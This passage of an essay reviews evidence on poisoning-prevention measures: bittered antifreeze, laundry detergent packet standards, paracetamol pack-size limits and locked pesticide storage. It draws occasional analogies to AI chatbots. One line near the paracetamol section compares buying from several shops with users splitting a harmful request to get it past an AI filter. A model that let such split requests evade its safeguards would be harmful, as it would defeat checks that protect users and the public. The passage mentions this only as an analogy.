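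There seem to be few such children. An invented example shows how a strong effect in the laboratory can nearly disappear in practice. Suppose 1,000 children get hold of antifreeze, and 900 of them would stop after one mouthful however it tasted. The additive makes 77 of the other 100 stop too, which is roughly the share of children in Sibert and Frude's experiment who took no more than 10 grams. Parents still call the poison centre 1,000 times, because every child has swallowed some. The additive prevents injuries only if some of those 77 children would otherwise have become seriously ill, and Oregon's records suggest that hardly any would have. A chatbot's refusals would have the same limitation if most of the people they deterred were never going to do harm.

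A study by Procter & Gamble, a maker of household products, supports the same conclusion. According to the opponents' statement in the House committee's report, the company found in 1990 that denatonium benzoate did not reduce the number of ingestions. Large ingestions were very rare and made up a similar share of cases whether or not the product was bitter. The antifreeze industry, which gave this study to Congress's researchers, opposed bittering laws until about 2004, so it had a reason to choose evidence against bittering.

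Adults who intend to harm themselves can keep drinking despite the taste. A bad taste also gives nobody else time to step in, and delay is the main reason to expect other kinds of means restriction to work. In Jobson and colleagues' data, intentional cases made up about one in six exposures but more than nine in ten deaths. An additive that prevented every accidental death would therefore have reduced total deaths by less than 7%.

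### What the field studies could have missed

A finding of no difference is convincing only if the study was large enough to detect one. For severe poisoning in children, 232 cases were too few. Suppose one in 200 children who swallow ordinary antifreeze becomes seriously ill. Among 232 children, we would expect about one serious case, or about half a case if the additive halved the risk, and no statistical test could tell those apart. Neither group had any deaths, so the study could not measure an effect on deaths.

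The other two measures, the number of calls and the median amount swallowed, were poorly suited to the question. The number of calls was unlikely to fall, because the additive works only after a child has swallowed some antifreeze. The median is the amount swallowed by the child in the middle of the range, so if only one child in ten would have drunk a lot, the additive could stop all of those children from doing so and hardly change the median.

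It is also unclear how many of the 232 children had swallowed a bitter product. The researchers classified cases by state and date, but some garages still held old, unbittered bottles, and the laws did not cover all antifreeze. Veterinarians told the Washington State Legislature (2011) that the state's 2008 law worked well but left a loophole for bulk containers. At the 2005 hearing, Jeffrey Bye of Prestone, the largest antifreeze manufacturer, said the company could not tightly control which states its products reached. Sara Amundson of the Doris Day Animal League, an advocacy group, pointed out that cars from other states could leak unbittered antifreeze in California. Misclassifying children in this way makes any benefit look smaller. If only 60% of the children in the bittered group had swallowed a bitter product, an additive that halved severe poisonings would appear to cut them by 30%.

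Jobson and colleagues had far more cases but an even less clear comparison. They seem to have counted all 17 states as having laws for the whole period from 2006 to 2013, although only three had passed one by mid-2005 and Washington followed in 2008. By the end of the period, manufacturers were bittering antifreeze nationwide, including in states without laws.

The studies therefore cannot rule out a modest reduction in severe child poisonings. They are more informative about suicidal ingestions, where serious outcomes are much more common and even 130 cases could reveal a large effect. The best argument that the laws did little for children is that serious harm was rare without them. A review of poison-centre deaths from 1985 to 2002, which the House opponents cited, found none from ethylene glycol among children under 12. The review may have missed some deaths, since the mayor of Albuquerque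 told the Senate committee that antifreeze had killed three children in New Mexico in recent years.

### Pets and the 2012 agreement

Much of the support for bittering came from people who wanted to protect animals. The Humane Society Legislative Fund's *Antifreeze and Engine Coolant Being Bittered Nationwide* (2012) gives estimates of 10,000 to 90,000 animals poisoned each year. Even the lower figure is far above the number of children harmed. Supporters also argued that the additive was cheap, at less than three cents a gallon, and could supplement caps and careful storage.

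The field studies counted people, so they do not settle whether bitter additives protect animals. Jobson and colleagues write that earlier work in Oregon and California also found no effect on animals, but the three studies they cite are about children and suicidal adults.

Laboratory evidence offers some support for bitter additives. In *Bitter taste sensitivity in domestic dogs (Canis familiaris)*, Gibbs, Winnig and colleagues (2022) found that dogs are much less sensitive to denatonium benzoate than humans are, but that 76 dogs given a choice between plain water and water with about 45 parts per million of the additive tended to avoid the bitter water. That concentration is 50% above California's legal minimum, and a thirsty dog that finds a puddle of sweet antifreeze with no plain water nearby may be less likely to avoid it.

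The industry's trade association questioned the additive's effectiveness and safety as late as 2004. It began to support it when more states started drafting laws that differed slightly from one another and a proposed federal law offered to protect manufacturers from lawsuits over the additive. Committees in both houses of Congress approved versions of the federal law, but it never passed. Opponents objected to the legal protection and feared that the chemical would build up in groundwater and make it undrinkably bitter. The federal environmental regulator said it lacked the data to assess that risk. In 2012 manufacturers agreed with the Humane Society Legislative Fund to bitter all antifreeze sold to consumers in the United States. This extended the additive to every state, so researchers no longer had the states without it that they would need for a better comparison.

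Poison centres have become less enthusiastic about bittering. Their national association once reviewed 3.8 million child poisoning incidents and recommended aversive agents for a few products, including ethylene glycol. The National Capital Poison Center's *Taste changes don't stop poisonings* now says that bittering sounds smart but does not work, and advises parents to keep poisons out of reach and supervise children closely. It describes a four-year-old girl who drank a dangerous amount of antifreeze containing a high concentration of Bitrex, and recovered after treatment. The centre also warns that the additive could lull parents into being less careful. The Animal Poison Control Center shared this worry about pet owners, and its parent charity stayed neutral on the federal bill. Nobody has measured this effect for antifreeze.

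Jobson and colleagues would rather replace ethylene glycol with a less toxic ingredient, which would protect people and animals whether or not they minded the taste. Manufacturers already sold antifreeze based on one alternative, propylene glycol, in 2005. But it could cost twice as much to produce, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Antifreeze Makers Face the Bitter Pill*.

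## The safety standard for laundry detergent packets

Adding a bitter substance to antifreeze made no measurable difference to poisonings. After many toddlers were poisoned by laundry detergent packets, manufacturers added a bitter substance, strengthened the film, made the containers harder to open and added warnings. Severe cases became much rarer among small children, but nobody can say which change caused the decline. Most of the people known to have died after swallowing packets were adults.

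### Why toddlers bit into the packets

A detergent packet holds enough concentrated liquid for one wash, inside a film that dissolves in water and so also in a wet mouth or hand. Packets were sold in Europe from 2001, according to Zutrauen, Cheesman and McFaull (2024) in *Pediatric injuries and poisonings associated with detergent packets*, but became widely available in the United States only in early 2012. They are soft and often brightly coloured, so a small child can easily mistake one for a sweet or a toy. Children aged 9 to 36 months account for about 75% of reported incidents among American children, according to *The exploration of size and toddler interaction with liquid laundry detergent capsules*.

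The packets are more toxic than ordinary detergent, for reasons researchers do not fully understand. *Pediatric exposures to laundry and dishwasher detergents* (Davis, Casavant and colleagues, 2016) compared the two using poison-centre records from 2013 and 2014. The odds of hospital admission were about five times as high with packets, and the odds of a serious medical outcome were about eight times as high. Poison centres issued a national warning in May 2012, within months of the packets' launch. In 2013, two children under the age of two died, and CPSC staff asked manufacturers to act.

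### What the standard requires

ASTM International, a technical standards organisation, published the *Standard Safety Specification for Liquid Laundry Packets* (F3159) at the end of 2015. The standard is voluntary, and its protections take effect at different moments.

| Part | Requirement | How it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | An opaque container | Children do not see the packets |
| Opening | A container that young children find hard to open, with six ways to comply | Fewer children reach the packets |
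| Film strength | Film that withstands a minimum squeezing force | Packets burst less easily in a hand or mouth |
| Film solubility | Film that dissolves only after a set time | The child or a parent has time to remove the packet |
| Taste | An aversive agent in the film | The child spits the packet out |
| Label | A clear warning about the hazard | Adults store the packets more carefully |

The American Cleaning Institute, the industry's trade association, says some manufacturers use zips that require more dexterity than a young child has, and others use caps that require more force than a young child can apply.

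A child who puts a laundry packet in their mouth can taste the bitter film before the detergent, whereas in bitter antifreeze the bitterness and the poison are mixed together. If the film holds long enough, the child may spit the packet out before any detergent escapes. The bitterness and the slower-dissolving film might therefore each do little without the other.

Manufacturers began changing their packaging before the standard was final. By June 2013, about 60% of the packets on American shelves had opaque containers, new warnings or both. By December 2016, 99% of products met the whole standard.

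Some European manufacturers had started earlier, agreeing through their trade association in 2012 to change their products and packaging and to promote safe storage. The European Union also set requirements for the film's taste and bursting strength. In April 2015 the Consumer Federation of America (2015) and other groups urged ASTM to adopt similar requirements. The American standard included both, but not the separate wrapper for each packet that the groups had also requested. Unlike the European Union's requirements, the American standard had no legal force.

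Evaluations of the 2012 European initiative had mixed results, according to *Impact of product safety changes on accidental exposures to liquid laundry packets* (2020), an American study funded by the American Cleaning Institute. One British evaluation used poison-service records from 2008 to 2015, including several years before the initiative. American researchers had only about one year of data from before manufacturers began changing the packets, because the product was so new.

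### Poison-centre calls before and after

Gaw, Spiller and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Interventions and Liquid Laundry Detergent Packet Exposures*, analysed 72,947 exposures that US poison centres recorded from 2012 to 2017. Nearly 92% involved children under six. The study used people aged six and over as a comparison group because most of the safety measures aimed to protect younger children. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia summarises the main changes in *The Effects of Safety Interventions on Exposure to Laundry Detergent Packets*.

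| Outcome | Under six, 2012–2015 | Under six, 2015–2017 | Six and over, 2012–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exposures | +110% | −18% | +292% |
| Swallowing | +106% | −29% | +203% |
| Hospital admissions | +63% | −55% | +207% |
| Serious medical outcomes | +78% | −33% | +168% |

Exposures among small children fell after 2015 while those among everyone else kept rising, so something probably protected small children. It may not have been the standard, because paediatricians and safety groups were running campaigns aimed at their parents at the same time. The comparison with everyone else is also imperfect, because the stronger, bitter film is on every packet, and the proportion of exposures with serious outcomes fell in both age groups.

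Even after the 18% fall, exposures among children under six were about 72% higher in 2017 than in 2012, when packets had just gone on sale. Eye exposures never fell, and among small children they rose by 199% over the six years.

### Counting by child or by packet

Gary Smith, senior author on the Gaw study, called the standard inadequate. In an interview, *Laundry Detergent Packets Still Poison Kids, Despite Tougher Standards*, he contrasted the 18% fall with the 40% to 55% reductions that followed the 1970 packaging law. The comparison is a little unfair because he measured the fall from 2015, when many packets already had some of the new features.

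The industry-funded study reached a much more favourable conclusion by adjusting for sales. It compared the year starting in July 2012 with 2017 and 2018, and counted about 10,000 accidental exposures a year among children under six in both periods. But Americans bought more than twice as many packets a year in the later period. Exposures per million packets sold fell by 57%, hospital admissions by 81% and major medical outcomes by 91%.

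The same disagreement appears in hospital data. *Liquid Laundry Packets Post-Implementation Period Report Through 2018* (Tark, 2019), prepared for CPSC, estimates emergency-department visits by children under five. Visits per million children fell from 211 in the first year to 169 in 2018, which was not a statistically significant change. Visits per million packets sold fell from 2.0 to 0.7, which was significant.

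Smith objects to citing the sales figures, which he compares to denying a problem with the Zika virus because mosquitoes have multiplied faster than infections. He is right that a child's injury matters just as much when sales are growing fast. But sales help to estimate how many poisonings would have happened without the changes, as medicine consumption did in the research on prescription drugs.

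Measuring the benefit relative to sales probably exaggerates it, though. A family that buys twice as many packets may still keep them in one tub under the sink, so its toddler's risk does not double. Some of the extra packets also went to homes without young children, and nobody knows how many.

Rodgers, the CPSC economist who had studied medicine caps, tried to isolate the standard's effect in *Evaluation of the impact of the voluntary safety standard for liquid laundry packets* (2021). He used an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier pattern forward and measures how far the later figures depart from it. After adjusting for sales, seasons and existing trends, he linked the standard to a 29% lower rate of exposures and a 37% lower rate of medically treated ones. These reductions are smaller than those from the simple comparison by sales, partly because he did not credit the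 standard with a decline that was already under way. He thought they might understate the full benefit, since they left out improvements that manufacturers made before 2015. Hanway and Rodgers (2020), in *Impact of the Voluntary Safety Standard for Liquid Laundry Packets*, analyzed emergency visits and found a larger reduction, of 49% to 62%.

The fall in severity does not depend on sales figures. The percentages in the industry-funded study imply about 460 hospital admissions in the first year and about 190 a year in 2017 and 2018. Better advice from poison centres may have kept some children out of hospital, but these would mostly have been mild cases, so the share of emergency patients who needed admission should have risen. Instead, Tark found that the share of under-fives whom emergency departments admitted or transferred fell from 12% to 4%. Doctors may also have become more willing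 to send these children home, but the evidence that poisonings became milder is fairly strong.

### Injuries since 2018

The early progress did not continue steadily. Exposures per million children under six rose from 393 in 2018 to 459 in 2020, then fell to 427 in 2022. Nationwide Children's Hospital's *New Study Finds Liquid Laundry Detergent Packet Exposure Burden among Young Children* (2024) reports 36,279 calls about packets from 2020 through 2022, for people of all ages.

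Hospital data look somewhat better. Nationwide Children's Hospital's *Study Finds Household Cleaning Products Remain a Leading Source of Child Injury* (2026) describes an analysis of emergency visits by children aged five and under. The injury rate from detergent packets, including dishwasher packets, peaked in 2015 and declined through 2022, when packets were still the leading cause of detergent injuries.

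CPSC's yearly estimates show how uncertain such figures are. Bragg estimates that packets caused 2,900 emergency visits for poisoning or chemical burns among children under five in 2022, with a 95% confidence interval of 1,700 to 4,100. Visits could fall by a third the next year and still be within that range. The estimates come from a sample of about 100 hospitals, so each recorded case represents many others, and a few more cases at one hospital can change the national estimate.

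CPSC published no packet estimate for 2023 because the standard error was 33.37% of the estimate, just over the agency's limit of 33%. The position of packets in the ranked list suggests a figure between 1,900 and 2,400, but that is too imprecise to show that injuries fell. Bragg's figures also leave out eye injuries that doctors did not record as poisoning or a chemical burn, so they are not directly comparable with Tark's.

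The standard seems to have done little to prevent eye injuries. In Canadian emergency departments, Zutrauen and colleagues found that packet poisonings fell by about 15% a year from 2015 to 2022 as a share of all recorded injuries, while eye injuries rose by about 17% a year from 2012 to 2022. The hospitals they studied do not represent the whole country, but American records show a similar pattern. Nearly a third of the Canadian children had squeezed or broken a packet, which a bitter taste does not discourage.

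### Why nobody knows which part worked

Suppose a harder-to-open container and a bitter film reach shops in the same month, and exposures fall by 30%. The records would look the same whether the container caused the whole drop, the film did, or each caused half. More years of data would not separate the two effects, because every later packet has both features. If two features work only in combination, as may be true of taste and slow-dissolving film, neither has a separate effect to find.

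Different starting dates can solve this problem. If one brand had added the bitter film six months before another, researchers could have compared the two during those months. Manufacturers did make their changes at various times from 2013 onwards, but the industry-funded study could not use those differences because neither the poison-centre records nor the sales data allowed it to calculate rates for individual products.

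The pattern of injuries gives some evidence of which changes worked. A better container should mainly reduce the number of children who reach a packet, while better film should reduce the harm to those who do. Relative to sales, admissions fell more than exposures, which suggests that the film contributed. The share of exposures involving children under two also fell, from 41% to 32%, as one might expect if the containers were hardest for the youngest to open. Neither finding is strong enough to justify dropping any part of the standard. An AI company that releases a model with new refusals, filters and identity checks on the same day will also have difficulty separating their effects. It could avoid this by introducing them at different times for different groups of users.

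### What the standard leaves out

Since nearly every product complied, the standard's main weakness lies in its requirements. A manufacturer can choose among six ways to make the container child-resistant, and doesn't have to meet the requirements of the 1970 Act, which include a test with panels of children. Nationwide Children's Hospital's *New Study Finds Only a Modest Decrease in Exposure to Laundry Detergent* (2019) gives this as a likely reason for the disappointing fall in exposures. Smith and his colleagues want the Act's test to be compulsory and each packet to have its own child-resistant wrapper. Like single-dose packs of pills, wrapped packets would stay protected even if somebody left the tub open. ASTM updated the standard in March 2022 but left its scope largely unchanged.

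Most of the known deaths were of adults with dementia, whom the standard was not mainly meant to protect. Tark lists 11 people who died from July 2012 to the end of 2018, only two of them children. Six of the nine adults had Alzheimer's disease or another dementia, and a seventh reportedly lacked full mental capacity. Another elderly man had mistaken a packet for a sweet. Small children made up 87% of exposures in the later poison-centre study, but all nine deaths it recorded from 2014 to 2022 were of adults, seven of them over 70.

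A container that most adults can open does little to stop an adult with dementia who no longer understands what is inside, and a printed warning may not help either. The bitter film might deter them, but none of these studies measured its effect on people with dementia. Experts advise caregivers to buy ordinary detergent instead of packets, which keeps the most dangerous form of the product out of the home.

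In early 2018, some teenagers began biting packets on purpose and posting the videos online. They knew the packets were not food, and an unpleasant taste may have been part of the dare. Exposures among adolescents rose from 7.6 per million in 2017 to 19.4 in 2018. Some of that increase may reflect publicity; America's Poison Centers' *Laundry Detergent Packets* warns that media coverage strongly affects how many people call. No case in Canada's hospital records mentioned the craze. Even in the United States, the adolescent rate in 2018 was only about a twentieth of the rate among children under six.

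## Smaller packs of paracetamol

In 1998 the United Kingdom limited how much paracetamol a shop could sell in one pack, hoping to reduce deaths from overdoses. Safety caps, bitter antifreeze and tougher detergent packets were meant mainly for small children who don't know what they are swallowing, but this limit added friction for people who knew what they were taking. Deaths fell, and the limit probably caused part of the fall. Researchers still disagree about how much, because deaths from other drugs fell too.

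### The 1998 limit on each sale

Paracetamol is safe at normal doses, but an overdose can cause fatal liver damage. By the late 1990s overdoses were common in the UK, and the resulting deaths and liver transplants were becoming more frequent. A law that took effect in September 1998 capped the size of packs sold without a prescription, with a lower cap for supermarkets and other ordinary shops than for pharmacies. The law also limited how much a customer could buy at once, and retailers voluntarily agreed to a stricter limit. The government set similar limits on aspirin so that people would not switch to it.

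The rule left paracetamol on sale to everyone, unlike a ban on a dangerous pesticide. *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2013) explains the reasoning. Earlier interviews with hospital patients had shown that many overdoses were impulsive and involved medicine already in the house. If smaller packs led families to keep less at home, a person in a sudden crisis would have less within reach. Getting more would take a trip to the shops, and the crisis might pass in that time.

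### How long the crises last

*A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research* (Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith, 2013) describes interviews with 60 people who had come to an Oxford hospital after larger paracetamol overdoses. Half had acted within an hour of first thinking about it, and a quarter within 15 minutes. Only seven had considered it for more than a week. More than half scored high or very high on a standard scale of suicidal intent, so short planning did not mean weak intent. Some of the purchases were impulsive too, as nearly a third of the people who had bought tablets for the overdose had planned it for less than an hour.

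More recently, Brand, Bale and colleagues (2024) asked a broader group of patients where their tablets had come from. Their paper, *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England*, covered 127 consecutive patients at a large general hospital in 2022, most of them aged 12 to 24. In 77% of cases the paracetamol was already in the home. Another 17% of patients had bought it for the overdose, and 6% had used both sources.

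Both studies fit the theory behind the limit, but neither shows that delay saves lives. They include only people who reached hospital alive, and those who died before then may have planned for longer.

Follow-up studies provide some indirect support. *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes* (Chidiac, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) traced 15,472 people admitted to hospitals in New South Wales, Australia, after intentional paracetamol poisoning. Over a typical follow-up of about five years, 78% had no further admission for intentional poisoning. Some may have harmed themselves in other ways, but the figure suggests that people who survive one crisis often do not make another attempt.

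The closest thing to a direct test of delay is a study, mentioned by Steeg and colleagues, of US states that required background checks or a waiting period before someone could get a handgun. These states had lower rates of firearm suicide, but the reviewers who assessed the study had very low certainty in the result. Background checks also turn some buyers away, so the study cannot isolate the effect of waiting. The main argument for delay is therefore that many crises are short.

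### Deaths and liver damage in England and Wales

Hawton and colleagues used an interrupted time series, as Rodgers did for laundry packets, with quarterly figures up to the end of 2009. Their main count covered people aged ten and over who died after taking paracetamol and no other drug, with or without alcohol. It included deaths that coroners recorded as suicides and those with an open verdict, meaning the person's intent was unclear.

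| Outcome | Average change per quarter (95% confidence interval) | Total over 11¼ years |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths with a suicide or open verdict | −17 (−25 to −9) | 765 fewer, or 43% |
| The same, plus accidental deaths | −22 (−30 to −14) | 990 fewer |
| Registrations for a liver transplant | −11 (−20 to −1) | 482 fewer, or 61% |
| Liver transplants carried out | −3 (−12 to +6) | No significant change |

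The 43% reduction compares about 23 deaths a quarter with the roughly 40 that the old trend predicted. Because that prediction projects a long way from less than six years of earlier data, Hawton and colleagues repeated the calculation assuming that deaths would have stopped rising without the rule. This lowered the estimated reduction to 35%.

The liver results are less certain. Under the same cautious assumption, the fall in registrations was no longer statistically significant. But doctors widened the criteria for registration in 2005, which should have increased the number. The 61% fall applies only to registrations, though it is sometimes quoted as a fall in deaths or transplants.

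Hospital care also improved over the period, and Hawton and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the decline in deaths. They argue that gradual improvements in treatment could not explain a sudden drop when the rule began, but their own checks cast doubt on whether there was a sudden drop.

### Fewer overdoses or smaller ones

The evidence on hospital admissions looks more consistent, though it has weaknesses. In a review of 12 UK studies described by Steeg and colleagues, admissions for self-poisoning fell by 11% to 31% in five of the six studies that measured them. The findings on deaths were mixed. Many of the studies followed patients for only a year or two. Steeg and colleagues rate the review's quality as critically low, partly because the reviewers had not registered their plan in advance, which was not yet standard practice. Later studies, covered by a second review, linked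 the limits to fewer deaths as well as fewer poisonings.

But in Oxford the number of people coming to hospital after a non-fatal paracetamol overdose did not fall. Gunnell and colleagues report an average of 567 cases a year from 1993 to 1998 and 602 a year from 1999 to 2009. The figures come from one hospital, but they include patients sent home without being admitted.

Both findings could be true if about as many people took overdoses as before, but fewer were ill enough to need a hospital bed. *UK legislation on analgesic packs* (2004), an earlier study by Hawton's group, supports this. It found that large paracetamol overdoses were 20% less common in the second and third years after the rule. Overdoses of another painkiller increased, but this had little or no effect on deaths. The limit therefore seems to have made poisonings less severe rather than less common, as a flow restrictor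 in a medicine bottle does.

This also helps to explain an awkward result from the Oxford interviews, in which 52 of the 58 people who answered the question said they would still have taken an overdose of paracetamol if the packs had been smaller. They may well have been right, but more than half of those interviewed had taken everything they had, so a smaller supply could have made the overdose less dangerous without preventing it.

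Printed warnings had less effect than smaller packs. Nearly half of the patients had noticed the warning on the pack, but most of them said it had made no difference. For a few, it had strengthened their decision.

The rule could have caused harm by pushing people with ordinary pain towards anti-inflammatory drugs, which can make the stomach bleed. Gunnell and colleagues found no rise in hospital admissions for such bleeding, but they caution that growing use of drugs that protect the stomach could have hidden one.

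### Whether deaths would have fallen anyway

Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007) made the main case against the rule in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*. The death rate from paracetamol in England and Wales peaked at 8.8 per million in 1997, the year before the rule, and fell to 5.3 per million by 2004. Deaths involving aspirin and antidepressants followed a similar pattern. Morgan and colleagues found little evidence that paracetamol deaths had fallen more than deaths from other drugs, and suggested that the fall might have followed the rule by coincidence.

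The early peak is not decisive, because manufacturers began changing their packs in January 1998, nine months before the law required it. The new packs could therefore have caused some of the fall in 1998. Hawton and colleagues tested this by moving the start date in their analysis back to January. Deaths were still significantly below the old trend, but the sudden drop disappeared. Deaths would decline gradually if families slowly used up their old packs, but also if drug deaths were falling generally, so the timing does little to show whether the smaller packs caused the decline.

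Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, replied to the comparison with other drugs. They argued that aspirin was a poor comparison because the same rule covered it, so a fall in aspirin deaths could be evidence that the rule worked. Antidepressant deaths, they argued, had probably fallen because doctors were prescribing different antidepressants. They added that failing to find a difference between two trends does not prove that there is none. Gunnell was not neutral, since he later worked on the Hawton study, but the point about aspirin is hard to dispute.

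Hawton and colleagues addressed the objection with more data. Deaths from all other drugs fell to 25% below their earlier trend, compared with 43% for paracetamol, and adjusting for those deaths barely changed the paracetamol result. A simpler calculation suggests a smaller effect. If paracetamol deaths had only matched the fall for other drugs, 75 of every 100 expected deaths would still have happened. About 57 did, roughly a quarter fewer. This estimate is crude, but it seems a more sensible guide to the rule's effect than the full 43%.

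The same pack limits applied in Scotland, but Scottish studies found no effect on deaths. Scotland has far fewer people than England and Wales, so a moderate effect would have been harder to detect there. Even so, the finding is a reason for caution about whether the limits reduce deaths.

### Why overdoses remain common

*Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses* (Ali, Radley and De Paoli, 2025) reports about 5,800 hospital admissions a year for paracetamol overdoses in Scotland from 2010 to 2021. The yearly total ranged from 5,489 to 6,368, with no lasting fall. These figures start 12 years after the pack-size rule and mix mild cases with severe ones, so they can't show whether the rule worked. Scotland's records are also poor. When the researchers asked for emergency-department figures, two health boards provided none and several others could not separate intentional overdoses from accidental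 ones.

Brand and colleagues cite an estimate of 50,000 hospital visits a year in England for overdoses of paracetamol alone. Deaths also continued, averaging 121 a year in England and Wales between 2000 and 2009. The limit clearly did not stop people from taking overdoses, but if it mainly made them smaller, it could have saved lives even with so many hospital visits.

A limit on each sale does not stop anyone from visiting a second shop. Nine of the 60 people in the Oxford interviews said they had known about the limit and had made more than one purchase because of it. Ten had tried to buy more than the guidance allowed in one transaction, and four had succeeded. Buckley and Gunnell cite a London study from three years after the rule, in which 46% of overdose patients had bought their tablets in a way that went against the spirit of the rule. They blame poor enforcement for the modest results.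 Even so, large overdoses became less common, which suggests that the extra trouble put some people off. People who split up a harmful request to get it past an AI filter are doing something similar to buying from several shops.

Ireland's experience suggests that tightening the limit may not help much. In 2001 Ireland introduced smaller packs than the UK's and allowed only one per transaction. *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol* cites poison centre calls suggesting that overdoses in Ireland became smaller in the first two years. But when Gunnell and colleagues compared 4,858 overdoses in England with 3,509 in Ireland from 2002 to 2007, the typical overdose was about the same size because people in Ireland had used more packs. Shops may have ignored the one-pack rule, or families may have bought paracetamol more often and built up the same stock at home, but the researchers had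 no sales figures to check this.

This weakens the argument for smaller packs in the UK but doesn't refute it. Brand and colleagues want regulators to consider lowering the UK's limits, which they note are the loosest among European countries with such laws.

### Australia's restrictions since February 2025

Australia restricted slow-release paracetamol first, moving it behind the pharmacy counter in June 2020 so that a pharmacist had to be involved in each sale. Cairns, Noghrehchi and Buckley (2023), in *The impact on poisonings of up‐scheduling of modified release paracetamol*, found no significant fall in overdoses. The poison centre in New South Wales received an average of 23 calls a month about these products before the change and 30 afterwards. Calls had already been increasing, and new treatment guidelines may have encouraged doctors to ring more often. Calls about other painkillers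 also rose, perhaps because people were switching, but the pandemic began at about the same time.

The broader restrictions took effect on 1 February 2025. The TGA, Australia's medicines regulator, reduced the maximum pack size in supermarkets and in the self-service part of pharmacies. People who need larger packs for regular pain relief can still buy them without a prescription under a pharmacist's supervision. Tablets in the smaller packs must also come in blister packaging, which takes longer to empty than a bottle. When it announced the decision in 2023, the TGA said paracetamol overdoses killed about 50 Australians a year and put about 225 in hospital with liver injury.

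The regulator considered a minimum age for buyers and a limit on packs per purchase, but adopted neither. Instead it encouraged shops to sell one pack at a time. Rose Cairns, who led the study of slow-release paracetamol, told InSight+ (2023), a medical news site, that she would have liked a compulsory limit. The British and Irish evidence supports her concern about repeat purchases, although Ireland's one-pack rule does not seem to have solved the problem.

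Some evidence supports an age limit. Chidiac and colleagues cite a Danish law that stopped under-18s from buying this type of painkiller, after which poisoning admissions in that age group fell by 17%. They also report that intentional paracetamol poisonings increased among adolescents in South Korea after the country allowed convenience stores and supermarkets to sell the drug in 2012. Neither comparison proves cause and effect, but both are consistent with the idea that easier access leads to more overdoses.

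In May 2026, Chidiac and colleagues called Australia's pack limits "too recent to be fully evaluated". Their hospital data end in 2020, so the data can serve only as a baseline. A good evaluation would need to record both the number of people who went to hospital and the severity of each overdose, since the British limit seems to have affected severity more than the number of hospital visits.

### People who plan ahead and people with a stock at home

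The limit does least for people who plan an overdose, because they have time to make several purchases. Brand and colleagues found that patients who had bought paracetamol for the overdose had higher suicidal intent and had taken larger overdoses than those who used what was at home. Of the patients who had bought any of their tablets, 71% needed the antidote, compared with 43% of those who had used only a home supply. So the limit tends to be least able to stop the people who face it directly when they buy tablets.

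Most of the others never encounter the rule during the crisis, because their tablets are already at home. It can help them only by having limited what the household bought in the preceding weeks or months. It doesn't stop a family from building up a stock over several shopping trips, and it doesn't limit large supplies on prescription. Brand and colleagues therefore advise households to keep only small amounts of painkillers and store them securely, particularly if a family member has harmed themselves before.

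Smaller packs are also unlikely to stop people from harming themselves again. In New South Wales, about one in five people admitted to hospital for intentional paracetamol poisoning later returned after poisoning themselves again, often with a different substance. Nearly four in five of them returned within a year. Chidiac and colleagues recommend better follow-up care after the first admission, because mental illness and substance use, which pack limits do not treat, probably drive repeated poisoning.

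## Locked storage, trained sellers and bans for pesticides

Limits on painkiller packs do little about tablets that are already in the house. Farming villages in Asia have a similar problem with pesticides, which families keep at home or in the fields for their crops. *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* (Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues, 2024) puts deaths from pesticide self-poisoning at 110,000 to 168,000 a year worldwide, or about one suicide in five.

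Sri Lanka has tried locking pesticides up, training shopkeepers to refuse risky sales, and banning the most dangerous ones. Locked storage made no measurable difference, and results from the main trial of the training are not yet available. Deaths fell sharply after the bans.

### A lockable container for each farm

*Effectiveness of household lockable pesticide storage to reduce pesticide self-poisoning* (Pearson, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2017) describes a cluster-randomised trial in 180 villages in rural Sri Lanka, with 53,382 households and about 224,000 people. The researchers randomly chose 90 villages to receive lockable containers, while the other 90 carried on as usual. They gave out 20,457 containers, enough for 95% of the households in the chosen villages that farmed or had recently used or stored pesticides.

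The design came out of four years of pilot work with farmers. Each tough plastic container had anchors so that the family could bury it securely. Families chose where to put it, and 95% chose the yard around the house. After checking the installation, the researchers mostly stayed away. They relied on posters and a reminder at village meetings every six months, because they thought a national programme could not keep up repeated visits to every home.

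Staff who did not know which villages had containers collected cases from hospitals, police and coroners for three years. The results below are for people aged 14 and over. The rate ratio is the rate in villages with containers divided by the rate in the others, so a ratio below 1 means the rate was lower in villages with containers.

| Outcome | With containers | Without | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
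|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticide self-poisoning | 611 | 641 | 0.93 (0.80 to 1.08) |
| Deaths from pesticide self-poisoning | 47 | 38 | 1.22 (0.79 to 1.87) |
| Deaths from self-harm by any method | 82 | 67 | 1.22 (0.88 to 1.68) |
| Non-fatal self-harm by any method | 1,135 | 1,153 | 0.97 (0.86 to 1.08) |

Villages with containers had 293.3 cases of pesticide self-poisoning per 100,000 person-years, and villages without them had 318.0 (a person-year is one person followed for one year). The best estimate is a 7% reduction, with a confidence interval from a 20% reduction to an 8% increase. A small benefit is therefore possible, but the one-third reduction the trial was designed to detect is very unlikely. The trial was large enough to detect a reduction of that size, because the villages had more cases than the researchers had planned for.

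For deaths from all self-harm, the interval runs from 12% fewer to 68% more. The difference of 15 deaths could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that the containers did harm, but the interval makes a large reduction in deaths unlikely. Before the trial, Pearson and colleagues worried that a container in the yard would bring pesticides closer to the home. At the end of the trial, 61% of surveyed households in the container villages were storing pesticides, compared with 52% in the others. This difference is consistent with their worry, although poisonings did not rise.

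The trial recorded only 18 poisonings among under-14s in the container villages and 15 in the others, too few to tell whether locked containers protect children, who might seem likely to benefit most.

### Who had the key

In five villages that the researchers monitored more closely, 72% of households said they were using the locked container after one year and 76% after two. A wider survey after three years found only 53% locking pesticides away, but it included households with no pesticides to lock up. Among households storing pesticides, about 87% said they locked them away at least sometimes, compared with about 10% in the villages without containers. These figures are self-reported, and households that locked up only "sometimes" could have left many containers open. Still, the containers were no more effective in the first year than in the third, so declining use probably does not explain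 the result.

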